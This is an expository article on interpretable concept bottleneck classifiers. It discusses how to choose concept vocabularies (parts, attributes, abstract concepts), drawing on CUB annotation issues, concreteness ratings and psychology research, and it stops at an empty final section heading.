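# Choosing concept vocabularies for interpretable classifiers: parts, attributes and abstract concepts

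## What a concept vocabulary does in an interpretable classifier

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that predicts a set of named concepts from its input and then computes the label from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it first scores concepts such as "red crown" and "webbed feet", then picks the species from those scores. An ordinary neural network predicts the species directly from the pixels, and its intermediate values have no names. Because a CBM's concepts are named, someone who doubts the label can look for a score that does not fit the photograph, correct it, and see whether the label changes.

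A model's concept vocabulary is the fixed list of names its explanations can use, so gaps and vague words in the list carry over into the explanations. If a bird classifier's list has no concept for beak shape, no explanation can mention it, even when it matters for telling two species apart. If two people would apply a word on the list to different birds, neither can show that the model applied it wrongly.

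Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the idea to two systems from 2009, one by Kumar and colleagues for recognising faces and one by Lampert and colleagues for identifying animals. Neural networks that learn the whole path from input to label soon became more accurate than such systems, and using named concepts seemed to mean accepting more errors. Koh and colleagues thought the loss in accuracy could be small. They showed how to turn any such network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that grows as a unit departs from the human annotation of its concept. The literature has grown quickly since. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, count 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images.

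### The two stages

The concept detector is a function g that turns an input x into k numbers, one for each concept in the vocabulary. The label predictor is a function f that turns those k numbers into a label. The whole model is f(g(x)), designed so that the input can affect the label only through the k numbers, which form the bottleneck. However, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports a "linearity problem" that causes recent CBMs to bypass the bottleneck entirely.

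Koh and colleagues tested the architecture on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, with ten clinical variables as concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying the species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotated parts and attributes. They used 112 yes/no attributes from it, such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the CUB annotations are noisy, they gave every photograph the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. The labels therefore describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a detector can be marked correct for "black wings" on a crow whose wings are out of the frame, even though a person couldn't check this against the picture.

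They also compared three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, the label predictor learns from human annotations and receives the detector's output only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the detector is trained first, and the label predictor learns from its output. In joint training, both learn at once, and a weight λ sets how heavily concept errors count relative to label errors. On CUB, the species error was 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network. Joint training closes most of the gap because the detector can adjust its concept scores to suit the label, so users who need the "wing colour" score to measure wing colour have reason to be wary of it. On the x-rays, the joint model was no less accurate than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a severity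 scale from 0 to 3.

### Scores, weights and corrections

The detector computes a probability for each concept. In the usual distinction, a soft CBM passes these probabilities to the label predictor unchanged, while a hard CBM first converts each one to 0 or 1 (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*). Most published models use graded scores of some kind. Some models combine the two approaches. In the independent model in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for example, the label predictor learns from true concept values but receives probabilities at test time.

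Suppose a soft CBM with two concepts and two classes receives a photograph of a woodpecker. It scores "red crown" at 0.9 and "webbed feet" at 0.95. The label predictor computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class. The weights for "red crown" and "webbed feet" are 2 and −1 for woodpecker, and −1 and 2 for duck.

| Class | From "red crown" (0.9) | From "webbed feet" (0.95) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
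| Woodpecker | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | −1 × 0.95 = −0.95 | 0.85 |
| Duck | −1 × 0.9 = −0.9 | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 | 1.0 |

Duck has the higher total, so the model outputs "duck". A person looking at the photograph sees a bird gripping a trunk with unwebbed toes and sets "webbed feet" to 0. The totals become 1.8 for woodpecker and −0.9 for duck, so the model now outputs the correct label, "woodpecker". A user's change to a concept score is called an intervention, and the model recomputes the label afterwards without retraining.

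Woodpecker's total minus duck's total is three times the difference between the two concept scores, so the label depends only on which concept scored higher. A hard CBM with the same weights would have converted both scores to 1 and produced a tie. The soft model chose "duck" because of a 0.05 gap between two concepts that it scored as almost certainly present, and a reader can't tell from the names "red crown" and "webbed feet" what such a gap means.

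Gaps of this kind can lead to information leakage, in which the label predictor uses information in the concept scores that the concepts' names do not express. Sun and colleagues give the example of a label predictor that separates dogs from cats by small differences in the probabilities of "head" and "tail", although both animals have heads and tails.

Koh and colleagues measured how much corrections help by replacing the model's concept values with the annotated ones, a few at a time. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected concepts in groups, because "red wing" and "black wing" are separate entries in the vocabulary and a person who can see the wing can settle them all at once. Accuracy rose there too, though it took several groups to produce a large gain. Independent training was the weaker option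 on the x-rays without corrections, but it came out ahead once all ten concepts had their true values, presumably because its label predictor had been trained on true values. An x-ray model trained jointly with a very small λ, which put much more weight on labels than on concepts, got slightly worse when its concept values were corrected. Software with access to the annotations made all of these corrections, so the results show the effect of perfect corrections but not how well people would make them.

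An intervention changes a number inside the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which knee swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still make the predicted grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis, but reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis. A user would therefore be wrong to take the explanation "if the knee were not swollen, the grade would be lower" as medical advice.

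### Scores without human annotators

All of this requires someone to have marked which concepts each training image contains. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, attribute the limited scale of such models to the enormous human effort this takes. Many recent CBMs avoid it by using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for a text. Within each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. After training, CLIP can score how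 well any phrase fits any image.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a CBM on such scores. They first compute the CLIP score of every concept phrase against every training image, which gives each phrase a profile across the training set. Then they train a new layer on top of an existing network so that each unit's profile matches that of its phrase, raising the values to the third power so that the strongest matches count most. They drop a concept if its unit's similarity to the phrase is below 0.45 on held-out images. Finally, they train a label predictor, a weighted sum with most of its weights at zero, which leaves 25 to 35 concepts per class. On ImageNet, a benchmark of well over a million photographs, the CBM reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network.

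Nobody labels the photographs for hats in this procedure, so a high score for "a hat" means that the unit agrees with CLIP about hats. For everyday objects, that may be nearly the same as agreeing with a person. Oikarinen and colleagues expect the match to be weaker for medical images and other specialised data, where they would still use human labels if available. Knab and colleagues note a concern in the literature that the method may only replace one limiting assumption, that annotated concepts are available, with another, that the pretrained model's scores can be trusted.

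Converting similarity scores into yes/no labels also requires choosing a cutoff. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) scores chest x-rays with a CLIP-like model pretrained on medical images, then splits the scores into two clusters, which become "yes" and "no". This clustering always produces a high group and a low group, even if the images in the high group don't contain the concept.

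### What a concept means and how the model detects it

A vocabulary word can fail in two ways, which Knab and colleagues call *concept semantics* and *grounding* problems. Concept semantics is the choice of which concepts the model uses and what they mean. Grounding is the link between a concept's name and the input patterns that activate its detector. Koh's bird attributes and Oikarinen's phrases both go from semantics to grounding, since the words are chosen before the detectors are built. Other methods work in reverse, with an algorithm finding recurring patterns in the data and a person or a language model then looking for names that fit them.

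A concept can fail because its detector responds to the wrong thing or because its name is unclear, and a classifier can have either fault and still predict the final label accurately. "Outdoors", one of the survey's examples, has a clear meaning, and most people would agree on which photographs it fits. But outdoor photographs often contain grass, so a detector may learn to respond to grass, and rewording the vocabulary will not fix that. A detector can also respond very reliably to one visual pattern but have a name so broad or vague that a user cannot tell what it responds to. Better training data will not help in that case, because the problem is the name.

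The two are not wholly independent, though. When CLIP supplies the scores, the grounding step takes a concept's wording as its input, so two phrasings that a person would treat as the same concept can produce different detectors.

### When a person can check an explanation

We call an explanation checkable if a person can tell, for each concept in it, whether the concept is present in the input, whether it bears on the label, and what happens if someone changes it.

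A person can check whether "webbed feet" is present by looking at the feet, as long as the photograph shows them and the term is not a matter of taste. Checking an explanation may also mean confirming that something is missing. In Oikarinen and colleagues' example of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most to the model's prediction, but the absence of "a rosy breast" also raises its confidence. To verify the whole explanation, a user has to check that the bird has no rosy breast.

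Whether a concept bears on the label depends partly on the label predictor. With a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its weight times its score, so a user can see that "webbed feet" added 1.9 to the score for duck. Koh and colleagues used a weighted sum for the birds, but for the x-rays they used a small three-layer network, which has no single weight for each concept. When they replaced that network with a weighted sum, which is easier to read, interventions became less effective, and they say they do not know why. Even with readable weights, the user has to know enough about ducks to judge whether the 1.9 is reasonable.

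The model can compute what follows from changing a concept, but it is hard for the user to know which change to make. Sun and colleagues describe a model that used "animal" as a concept for recognising cats, and they find it unclear how adding or removing "animal" should affect the label. Even when the concept is concrete, the user has to choose a score for it. Knab and colleagues observe that a score of zero can mean weak evidence that the concept is present, evidence that it is absent, or not knowing either way.

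An ImageNet model built by Oikarinen and colleagues labelled a photograph of a kitchen strainer "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, and scored the concept "a hat" at 2.70. When they set that score to 0, the label changed to "strainer". But they had rescaled the scores so that every concept averages zero over the training images. A score of 0 therefore gives the strainer the hat score of an average photograph, whereas a user who entered 0 would most likely have meant that there was no hat.

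## Deciding whether a concept can be checked by looking

Correcting the score for "a hat" was easy because anyone who looks at the photograph sees a strainer and no hat. If the concept had been "household object", the same user could have agreed with a high score but would have had nothing in particular to look for. Sun and colleagues think that a vocabulary should consist mainly of perceptual concepts, which a viewer can see in the image without further reasoning. They give "tail" as an example of a concept to include and "animal" as an example of one to leave out.

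### The case against "animal"

Sun and colleagues complain that interventions on "animal" have an unclear effect, and they also object to the concept itself. They accept that every cat is an animal but argue that nobody sees this in the photograph, because a viewer needs prior knowledge to link the cat to the broader class.

Prior knowledge matters here because a viewer may have to identify an object before applying it. Suppose a dark shape on a sofa might be a cat or a cushion. Someone who doubts the label "cat" can look for a tail without first deciding what the shape is. But if they can only infer "animal" from "cat", then "animal" can't serve as a check on the label.

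The complaint about interventions depends more on the list of classes than Sun and colleagues acknowledge. CIFAR-10, one of their test datasets, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so with sensible weights, raising "animal" clearly favours the animals and lowering it favours the vehicles. In a dataset of cat breeds, "animal" is true of every photograph, so a label predictor could use its score only through small differences that mean nothing to a reader. In both datasets, it is unclear what situation an edited "animal" score describes. Setting "tail" to 0 describes a cat whose tail is missing or out of sight, and such photographs exist, whereas setting "animal" to 0 and leaving "fur" and "whiskers" unchanged describes a stuffed toy at best. Even if the task were to tell cats from toys, concepts for stitching and button eyes would work better than "animal".

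A broad concept can also come close to naming the class, a difficulty that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. The explanation "This is a cat because it is feline" is true but uninformative, and correcting the "feline" score amounts to correcting the label. The problem is a matter of degree. Among the CIFAR-10 classes, a "yes" for "animal" leaves six possible labels, while a "yes" for "feline" leaves one. This problem is separate from that of inference, since a viewer has to infer "courage" from a photograph of a firefighter, but the word doesn't identify the occupation.

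Sun and colleagues built a system that pairs parts with adjectives. They measured its accuracy and how much information leaked through its concepts, but they did not ask people to check or correct its explanations. The preference for "tail" therefore depends on the argument, and most of the relevant evidence comes from psychology.

### Two meanings of "abstract"

In Sun and colleagues' view, "animal" and "courage" are both abstract concepts because a viewer has to infer them, but they are abstract for different reasons. "Animal" is a superordinate category, a broad class that contains the class the model has to predict. "Courage" is a non-physical concept, which means it doesn't refer to a physical object or surface.

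*On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) distinguishes concreteness from specificity. Concreteness is the degree to which people can perceive what a word refers to, and specificity is how narrow a category the word picks out. "Theory" is low in concreteness because nobody can see or touch a theory. "Furniture" is low in specificity because it covers tables, couches and chairs. It has no typical look, but each piece of furniture can be seen and touched. Specificity, unlike concreteness, only makes sense in comparison with other concepts.

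Writers often confuse whether a concept can be perceived with how general it is. In *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, Bolognesi and Caselli (2023) attribute some of this confusion to differences between disciplines. Cognitive scientists usually use "abstraction" to mean detachment from perception, while computer scientists tend to use it to mean inclusiveness. Bolognesi and colleagues quote a dictionary of psychology that gives "fish" and "hypocrisy" as examples under a single definition. In *SimLex-999*, a test set for language models, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) define concreteness as having a directly perceptible physical referent. Yet they describe "sheriff" as a concrete part of the larger abstract category "police", although police officers are as visible as sheriffs.

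Generic words are only somewhat more likely to be hard to perceive, so the distinction can matter in practice. Across 13,518 English nouns, Bolognesi and colleagues found a correlation between specificity and concreteness of 0.26 to 0.36, depending on how they measured specificity. They took concreteness from ratings that people had given in a large survey, and specificity from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to particular. One of their three specificity measures is (1 + d)/20, where d is the number of broader categories above a word and 20 is the greatest depth of the tree. On a five-point scale, nouns from WordNet's branch for physical things averaged 4.31 for concreteness, while nouns from its branch for abstractions averaged 2.75. Their average specificity, also on a five-point scale, differed much less, at 2.19 for physical things and 1.94 for abstractions.

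The link between specificity and concreteness looks stronger when people judge specificity themselves. In *Specificity ratings for English data*, Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli (2024) asked native speakers to pick the most specific and the most generic word from sets of four. These judgements correlated with concreteness at 0.55, with plenty of exceptions. On scales from 0 to 1, "body" scores 0.195 for specificity and 0.994 for concreteness, while "neurotic" scores 0.8 and 0.163.

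Nouns and adjectives can both be abstract in either sense:

| | Perceptual | Abstract: superordinate category | Abstract: non-physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | tail, beak, hat | animal, furniture | courage, theory |
| Adjective | pointed, yellow, furry | feline, vertebrate | friendly, urgent |

A rule such as "use only nouns" or "add adjectives to make it concrete" would therefore not keep abstract concepts out. Bolognesi and colleagues quote an older account of abstraction that contrasts "furry dog" with "friendly dog". The two phrases differ only in the adjective, but a photograph can show whether a dog is furry and not whether it is friendly.

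The two kinds of abstract concept also cause different problems for someone checking an explanation. Most people would agree on whether a photograph shows an animal, but "animal" adds little to an explanation once they know the label. "Friendly" could add a good deal, but two people may disagree about whether the same dog looks friendly. If a task needs an abstract concept, the remedy will depend on which kind it is.

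### Recognising an animal at a glance

The claim that nobody can perceive "animal" is hard to defend if taken literally. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each one contained an animal. People answered correctly about 94% of the time, and their brain activity already differed between photographs with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the flash. That leaves little time for a viewer to identify a cat, recall that cats are animals and conclude that the photograph contains an animal.

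A person needs some experience of animals to see a tail as a tail and not as a piece of rope, so "tail" involves inference, as "animal" does. The visual system may make both inferences too fast for the viewer to notice. Neither speed nor freedom from prior knowledge therefore distinguishes the two concepts.

The concepts "has a tail" and "animal" differ in the evidence a viewer can give for them. To show that the cat has a tail, viewers can point to the tail, and a doubter can look at the same spot. To show that there is an animal, they can point to the whole cat, which is also their evidence for "cat", or they can mention the head, legs and fur, which are the concepts the vocabulary should have contained. If the image was flashed for only 20 milliseconds, they may be unable to name any evidence, even when their answers are accurate.

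The same holds for a concept detector. Even if it recognised animals almost perfectly, a user who saw a high "animal" score would learn only that the model's classification matched their own. This supports Sun and colleagues' advice, although the reason they give for it, that people cannot observe "animal" directly, is wrong.

### Categories and their parts

Evidence for "animal" is hard to point to partly because it changes from one photograph to the next. A snake has no legs and a jellyfish has no head, so the word gives a user no hint of where to look. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, found that this is typical of broad categories. When they asked people to list attributes, people listed few for broad categories such as furniture, many for narrower ones such as chairs, and only slightly more for the most specific ones, such as kitchen chairs.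 The outlines of objects also overlapped far more within a category like "chair" than within one like "furniture".

Rosch and colleagues called the level of "chair" the basic level. They had expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic-level words too, but their participants' answers showed that "tree", "fish" and "bird" were. In a classifier of bird species, "bird" is superordinate to "crow", yet it is much easier to picture than "animal" because birds have a recognisable shape. Whether a concept is superordinate depends on the classes in the task, and some people can picture it more easily than others.

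In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) found that parts, such as legs and handles, made up much of what people listed as attributes of basic-level categories, but very little of what they listed for superordinate categories. Basic-level categories tended to differ from one another in their parts, whereas the kinds within one basic-level category shared their parts and differed in other ways.

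This suggests that a list of parts will be very useful when the labels are things like chairs and cars, but won't help much with bird species, which all have beaks and wings. Sun and colleagues make the same observation about fish. Having a tail does little to identify a fish, but a "fan tail" points to a goldfish and a "veil tail" to a betta. Parts can also fail to separate basic-level categories such as dogs and cats, which share nearly all their visible parts.

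These studies are evidence that words for parts come naturally to people, but not that people can verify the parts in a photograph. The participants who listed attributes worked from the name of a category. Someone can correctly list "engine" for a car even though most photographs of cars don't show one.

### What concreteness ratings pick out

Concreteness ratings look promising as a way to sort thousands of candidate words. Both studies of specificity use the ratings from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman. More than 4,000 people scored words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), with about 25 people rating each word. The instructions described a concrete word as one easiest to explain by pointing or demonstrating, and an abstract word as one easiest to explain with other words. For example, one could explain "couch"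 by showing a picture, but there is no simple way to demonstrate "justice".

The ratings separate perceptual concepts from non-physical ones. In a public copy of the data (*concreteness ratings*), "bald" averages 4.69 and "hairy" 4.48, while "spitefulness" averages 1.80 and "untruthfulness" 1.73.

They do not separate perceptual concepts from superordinate categories. Words for broad groups of animals score about as high as words for things one can see on an animal or a person:

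| Word for a group | Average rating | Word for a visible feature | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| canine | 4.71 | bald | 4.69 |
| arachnid | 4.65 | bearded | 4.62 |
| feline | 4.38 | hairy | 4.48 |
| vertebrate | 4.38 | beardless | 4.36 |

Any cutoff low enough to keep "hairy" also keeps "canine" and "arachnid", because raters had to judge whether people can sense what a word refers to. A person can explain "animal" by pointing to a cat, just as they can explain "tail" by pointing to the cat's tail. Bolognesi and colleagues report from earlier work that although "animal" may be more abstract than "dog", its members are all concrete.

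A high rating doesn't mean that a photograph will show the thing, either. "Thyroid" averages 4.61, although the gland is inside the neck. Similarly, a vertebrate is defined by its backbone, which is hidden under its skin.

Some weaknesses of the ratings matter less for images than for other inputs. Brysbaert and colleagues told raters to consider all the senses as well as actions, but the results still followed sight and touch most closely. "Deafening" scored 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, although people in another study had rated both as extremely strong experiences of hearing. A concreteness cutoff would therefore remove some of the best concepts for a sound classifier. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, which cover 39,707 concepts, suit images better because they include separate ratings for vision, touch, hearing and other senses. "Animal" would presumably also score well for vision, since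 animals are easy to see.

Scores near the middle of the scale need particular care, because a 3 may hide a split between people who find a word concrete and people who find it abstract. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, note that people agree strongly about extreme cases such as "cat" and disagree more about words in between. Brysbaert and colleagues found two peaks in the distribution of their average ratings, one for concrete words and one for abstract words, which some psychologists take as a sign that concreteness is not a single scale.

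Words with several meanings cause a further problem, because raters see each word alone. Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues warn in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings* that a single rating may mix several meanings. Ravelli and colleagues give the example of "field", which is concrete in a field of tomatoes and abstract in a field of research. An automatic lookup can also go badly wrong. In Ravelli and colleagues' data, people gave "crown" a specificity of 0.908, but the WordNet measure, which uses only the first meaning listed, gave it 0.125. In a vocabulary for birds, "crown" means the top of the head, which may be neither the meaning raters had in mind nor the one WordNet lists first.

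Concreteness ratings are thus useful for finding non-physical words in a long list, though a person should review words with mid-range ratings. A safer way to catch "animal" than a cutoff on specificity is to check whether each concept is a broader category that contains one of the classes. No single-word score can replace this check, because it depends on both the concept and the class. A specificity cutoff would also remove "body", which is generic but visible.

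### Who is looking

Whether someone can check a concept by looking depends on who they are, a distinction Sun and colleagues don't make when they speak of concepts that "humans" can perceive. In Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays, a radiologist can point to a bone spur or to the place where the joint space has narrowed. Most patients would see only grey shapes, and telling them that the model found a bone spur would not help them find it.

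Some concepts are obscure only because of their names. When Sun and colleagues ran their system on photographs of albatrosses, it predicted "slight dihedral shape" as one of the concepts for a wing. A dihedral is the angle between wings held in a shallow V. A reader who doesn't know the word can learn it from that definition and then check the photograph. Bone spurs are harder to check, because people can't learn from a definition how to tell a spur from the normal edge of a bone. One way to distinguish these cases is to give people a definition and a labelled example, then see whether they can find the feature in a new image. If they can, the vocabulary needs a plainer word or a glossary, and if they can't, the concept suits only a trained audience.

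Expertise also changes how much people see at a given category level. Rosch and colleagues mention a former aircraft mechanic who could list far more attributes of aeroplanes than the other participants. A vocabulary for mechanics could use distinctions that would be useless to passengers.

Experts can also recognise things at a glance, which raises the same problem as "animal". A dermatologist may see immediately that a mole looks malignant but be unable to say why. The speed of that judgement doesn't make "malignant-looking" any easier to check. A vocabulary for dermatologists should contain features they can point out to a colleague.

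### A working criterion

These considerations suggest that a viewer can check a concept by looking if, without knowing the label, they can outline the part of the image that settles whether the concept is present and describe a change to that part alone that would change the answer. The viewer should be from the intended audience, and the image should be of the kind the model will receive.

"Tail" meets the criterion because the viewer can outline the tail and imagine the cat without it. "Red crown" also meets it, because the viewer can outline the top of the bird's head and imagine it black. If a concept is absent, such as the rosy breast that a woodpecker lacks, the viewer outlines the place where it would be. "Animal" fails the second half of the criterion, because the viewer outlines the whole cat and the answer changes only if something else replaces the cat. "Courage" fails the first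 half, because one person might outline the firefighter's face and another the flames, and neither region is enough to decide whether courage is present.

Before training anything, vocabulary builders can test whether a concept can be checked by looking. They can show the same images to several members of the audience, ask each person to outline the concept, and see how much the outlines overlap. Asking only whether the concept is present would not be enough, because people would agree on whether an image contains an "animal".

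Some concepts fall near the edge:

- **"Outdoors"** has evidence spread over most of the image, such as sky, grass and daylight. It passes, because a viewer can imagine the same bird in front of a wall indoors.
- **"Bird"**, in a classifier of bird species, has a recognisable outline but fails for the same reason as "animal". No change removes the bird and leaves a crow. "Beak" and "feathers" cover most of the same evidence and pass.
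- **"Female"** has a concreteness rating of 4.57. In many ducks the sexes have different plumage, so a birdwatcher can outline brown feathers, and "brown plumage" is then the better concept. Where the sexes look alike, no photograph of the plumage settles the question.
- **"Undercooked"**, rated 4.38, depends on the kind of image. A photograph of a sliced chicken breast can show it, and a photograph of a whole roast chicken usually can't.
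- **"Punctuality"** is one of the examples that Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, place in the middle of the scale from concrete to abstract. A viewer could outline a clock and a person at a desk, but the photograph doesn't show when the person was due.

A concept that can be checked by looking may still be hidden in a particular photograph, as webbed feet are when a duck swims in muddy water. A viewer who outlines nothing may mean that the feet have no webbing or that they are out of sight, so anyone collecting outlines should offer "cannot tell" as a separate answer.

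## Choosing descriptive attributes that people apply consistently

All bird species have beaks and wings, so a bird vocabulary needs words for what those parts look like. A cardinal, unlike a crow, has a red crown and a cone-shaped beak. "Red" and "cone-shaped" are descriptive attributes, which describe a property of an object or one of its parts.

People usually agree less about attributes than about parts. Two people looking at a woodpecker will agree that it has a beak, and both can outline it, but one may call the beak long and the other may not. Both see the photograph correctly but set different thresholds for "long", so a concept detector trained on both people's answers has no single threshold to learn.

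### Attributes that a photograph cannot show

In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) aimed to recognise animals for which they had no training photographs. A model that had learned "stripes" and "hooves" from other animals could recognise a zebra from a description alone. For the descriptions, they used a table by the psychologist Daniel Osherson that records how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal. They collected over 30,000 photographs of the same animals and called the dataset Animals with Attributes.

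The table describes kinds of animal rather than photographs, so it covers whatever people know about an animal. *Multi-task CNN Model for Attribute Prediction* (2016) lists nine groups for the 85 attributes. The groups for colour, texture, shape and body parts include attributes a viewer can look for, such as "black", "stripes", "bulbous" and "hooves". The groups for activity, behaviour, nutrition, character and habitat include "swims", "nocturnal", "plankton", "timid" and "arctic". The list also has "smelly" and "new world", which means animals from the Americas.

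The dataset gives each kind of animal a single set of values, so it labels every otter photograph "swims", whether the otter is swimming or asleep on a rock. A detector can even predict "nocturnal" accurately by recognising a raccoon and outputting the table's value for raccoons. That prediction doesn't help a user who doubts the label "raccoon", because nothing in the photograph could confirm or refute that the animal is nocturnal.

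These attributes are still in use. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced a second version of the dataset with new photographs and the same 50 animals and 85 attributes, and *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses all 85 as concept labels. *VL-Taboo* (2022), a study of models like CLIP, had no labels showing which attributes fit each photograph, so it kept the attributes whose similarity to the image exceeded a cutoff. This left about 20 per class. The filter may not remove "nocturnal", since a model trained on text about raccoons could easily match the word to a picture of one.

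Giving annotators a rule for which attributes to mark is safer. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), annotators were told to mark only what they could directly see, not attributes the object may have but the image doesn't show. Vocabulary builders need the same rule when a language model proposes the attributes, because such models readily describe a dog's temperament along with its coat.

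### How CUB organises and labels its attributes

Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took CUB's vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds, so it consists of words that birdwatchers already use to tell species apart. The vocabulary has 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups. Most groups describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, and none concerns diet or temperament.

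| Kind of property | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 16 | belly, wing, crown, eye |
| Pattern | 6 | breast, back, tail |
| Shape | 4 | beak, wing, whole bird |
| Length or size | 2 | beak length, size of the whole bird |

An annotator answers one question per group, such as "What colour is the belly?", by picking from a list, in this case of 15 colours. Because the question names the part, all annotators know where to look, whereas "yellow" alone could refer to any part of the bird.

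Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than species labels. Five workers marked the position of each body part, but Koh and colleagues say that each attribute label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. They mention that some workers reported a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one for the same species.

After the majority vote within each species, Koh and colleagues dropped every attribute that remained in fewer than 10 species, which left 112 of the 312. This filter helps training because a detector learns poorly from few positive examples. But it can make explanations worse by removing, for example, an attribute that is found in only three species but is the best way to recognise them.

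Because of the vote, a bird can be labeled as having a striped breast even when it is seen from behind. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, as well as those that arise when a species' sexes or age groups look different. For instance, if most of the cardinals in the dataset were red males, the brown females would be labeled red too. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that voting improves overall performance but may make a model less fair in some cases.

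Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species labels match what workers reported for each photograph on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Among the answers that workers had marked as definite, a little over half of the total, agreement was still only 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

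In 64–65% of the mismatches, the worker reported an attribute that the species label lacks. These make up roughly 12% of all pairs. In another 6%, the species label has an attribute that the worker didn't report, such as a striped breast on a bird seen from behind. Unusual plumage can cause the first kind of mismatch, and so can near-synonyms. If 45% of workers call a species' belly red and 45% call it rufous, neither word reaches half, so the species label has no belly colour.

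The workers' labels can't be treated as ground truth either. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of only a bird's head for which the worker had also labeled the body and tail. When they trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' yes/no answers alone, the best one was right 37.5% of the time.

A CBM can still do very well on the species labels, because a model that recognises the species can output every attribute it learned for that species. A CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained matched 94.8% of the labels. They argue that a detector that relied on the evidence in each photograph would match only about 82%, so a much higher match rate must come from recognising the species. The argument is broadly sound, but 82% is too exact a limit, because some of the mismatches are workers' mistakes and a careful observer might agree with the species labels more often than the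 workers did.

Anyone building a new dataset can avoid much of this by keeping the labels for each photograph, asking several people for each label, and recording "not visible" separately from "absent".

### Length, size and colour

"Long" is a gradable word, meaning that things can be more or less long. Its cutoff depends on the comparison class, the set of things you compare with. A hummingbird's beak is long for a bird of its size but shorter than a crow's. An annotator thinking of small birds and one thinking of all birds may therefore label the same beak differently, and each will be correct by their own standard.

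The instructions can say what to compare the object with. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* told workers that "long" and "tall" meant significantly longer or taller than a human. This gives everyone the same standard, but workers still have to know how big the object is, and a close-up of a model train looks much like a real one. CUB's question about beak length is better in this respect, because its three answers are longer than the head, about the same, and shorter. The head is usually visible next to the beak, so a viewer can compare the two without knowing the size of either. However, a beak that points at the camera can look shorter than it is.

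Words like "striped" are easier to apply consistently. A bird's breast can be more or less striped, but having any stripes at all is a natural minimum to start from. People may still differ over faint or partial stripes, and a definition can specify how many stripes are required.

CUB defines overall size in inches, with "small" as 5 to 9 inches and "medium" as 9 to 16. The bands are precise, but a photograph without a scale can't show which one applies. An object's length in an image is proportional to its real length divided by its distance from the camera, so a 6-inch bird at 10 feet looks as long as a 12-inch bird at 20 feet. A familiar object at the same distance as the bird, such as a garden fork, would provide a scale, but most bird photographs don't include one.

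Yet size is among the more consistent attributes in CUB. Saralajew and colleagues found that size and overall colour match the species labels much more often than fine details of shape or the tail do. Annotators presumably recognise a gull or a sparrow and recall how big such birds are, so consistent answers don't show that people read the attribute from the image. In a bird classifier, "small" has the same weakness as "nocturnal" because the viewer has to partly identify the bird before answering.

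People can see the same colour and name it differently, because they put the boundaries between red, rufous and brown in different places. Evening light makes a white breast look yellow, and a viewer with red-green colour blindness may be unable to judge "red crown". A longer list of colours has more boundaries, so merging similar colours is the obvious remedy. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) reworded some dataset labels to make them less ambiguous for the people in their study, and their sparrow concepts include "warm-colored chest". But a broad colour word loses detail, which matters if two species differ only in whether the belly is red or rufous.

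### Comparing images instead of labelling them

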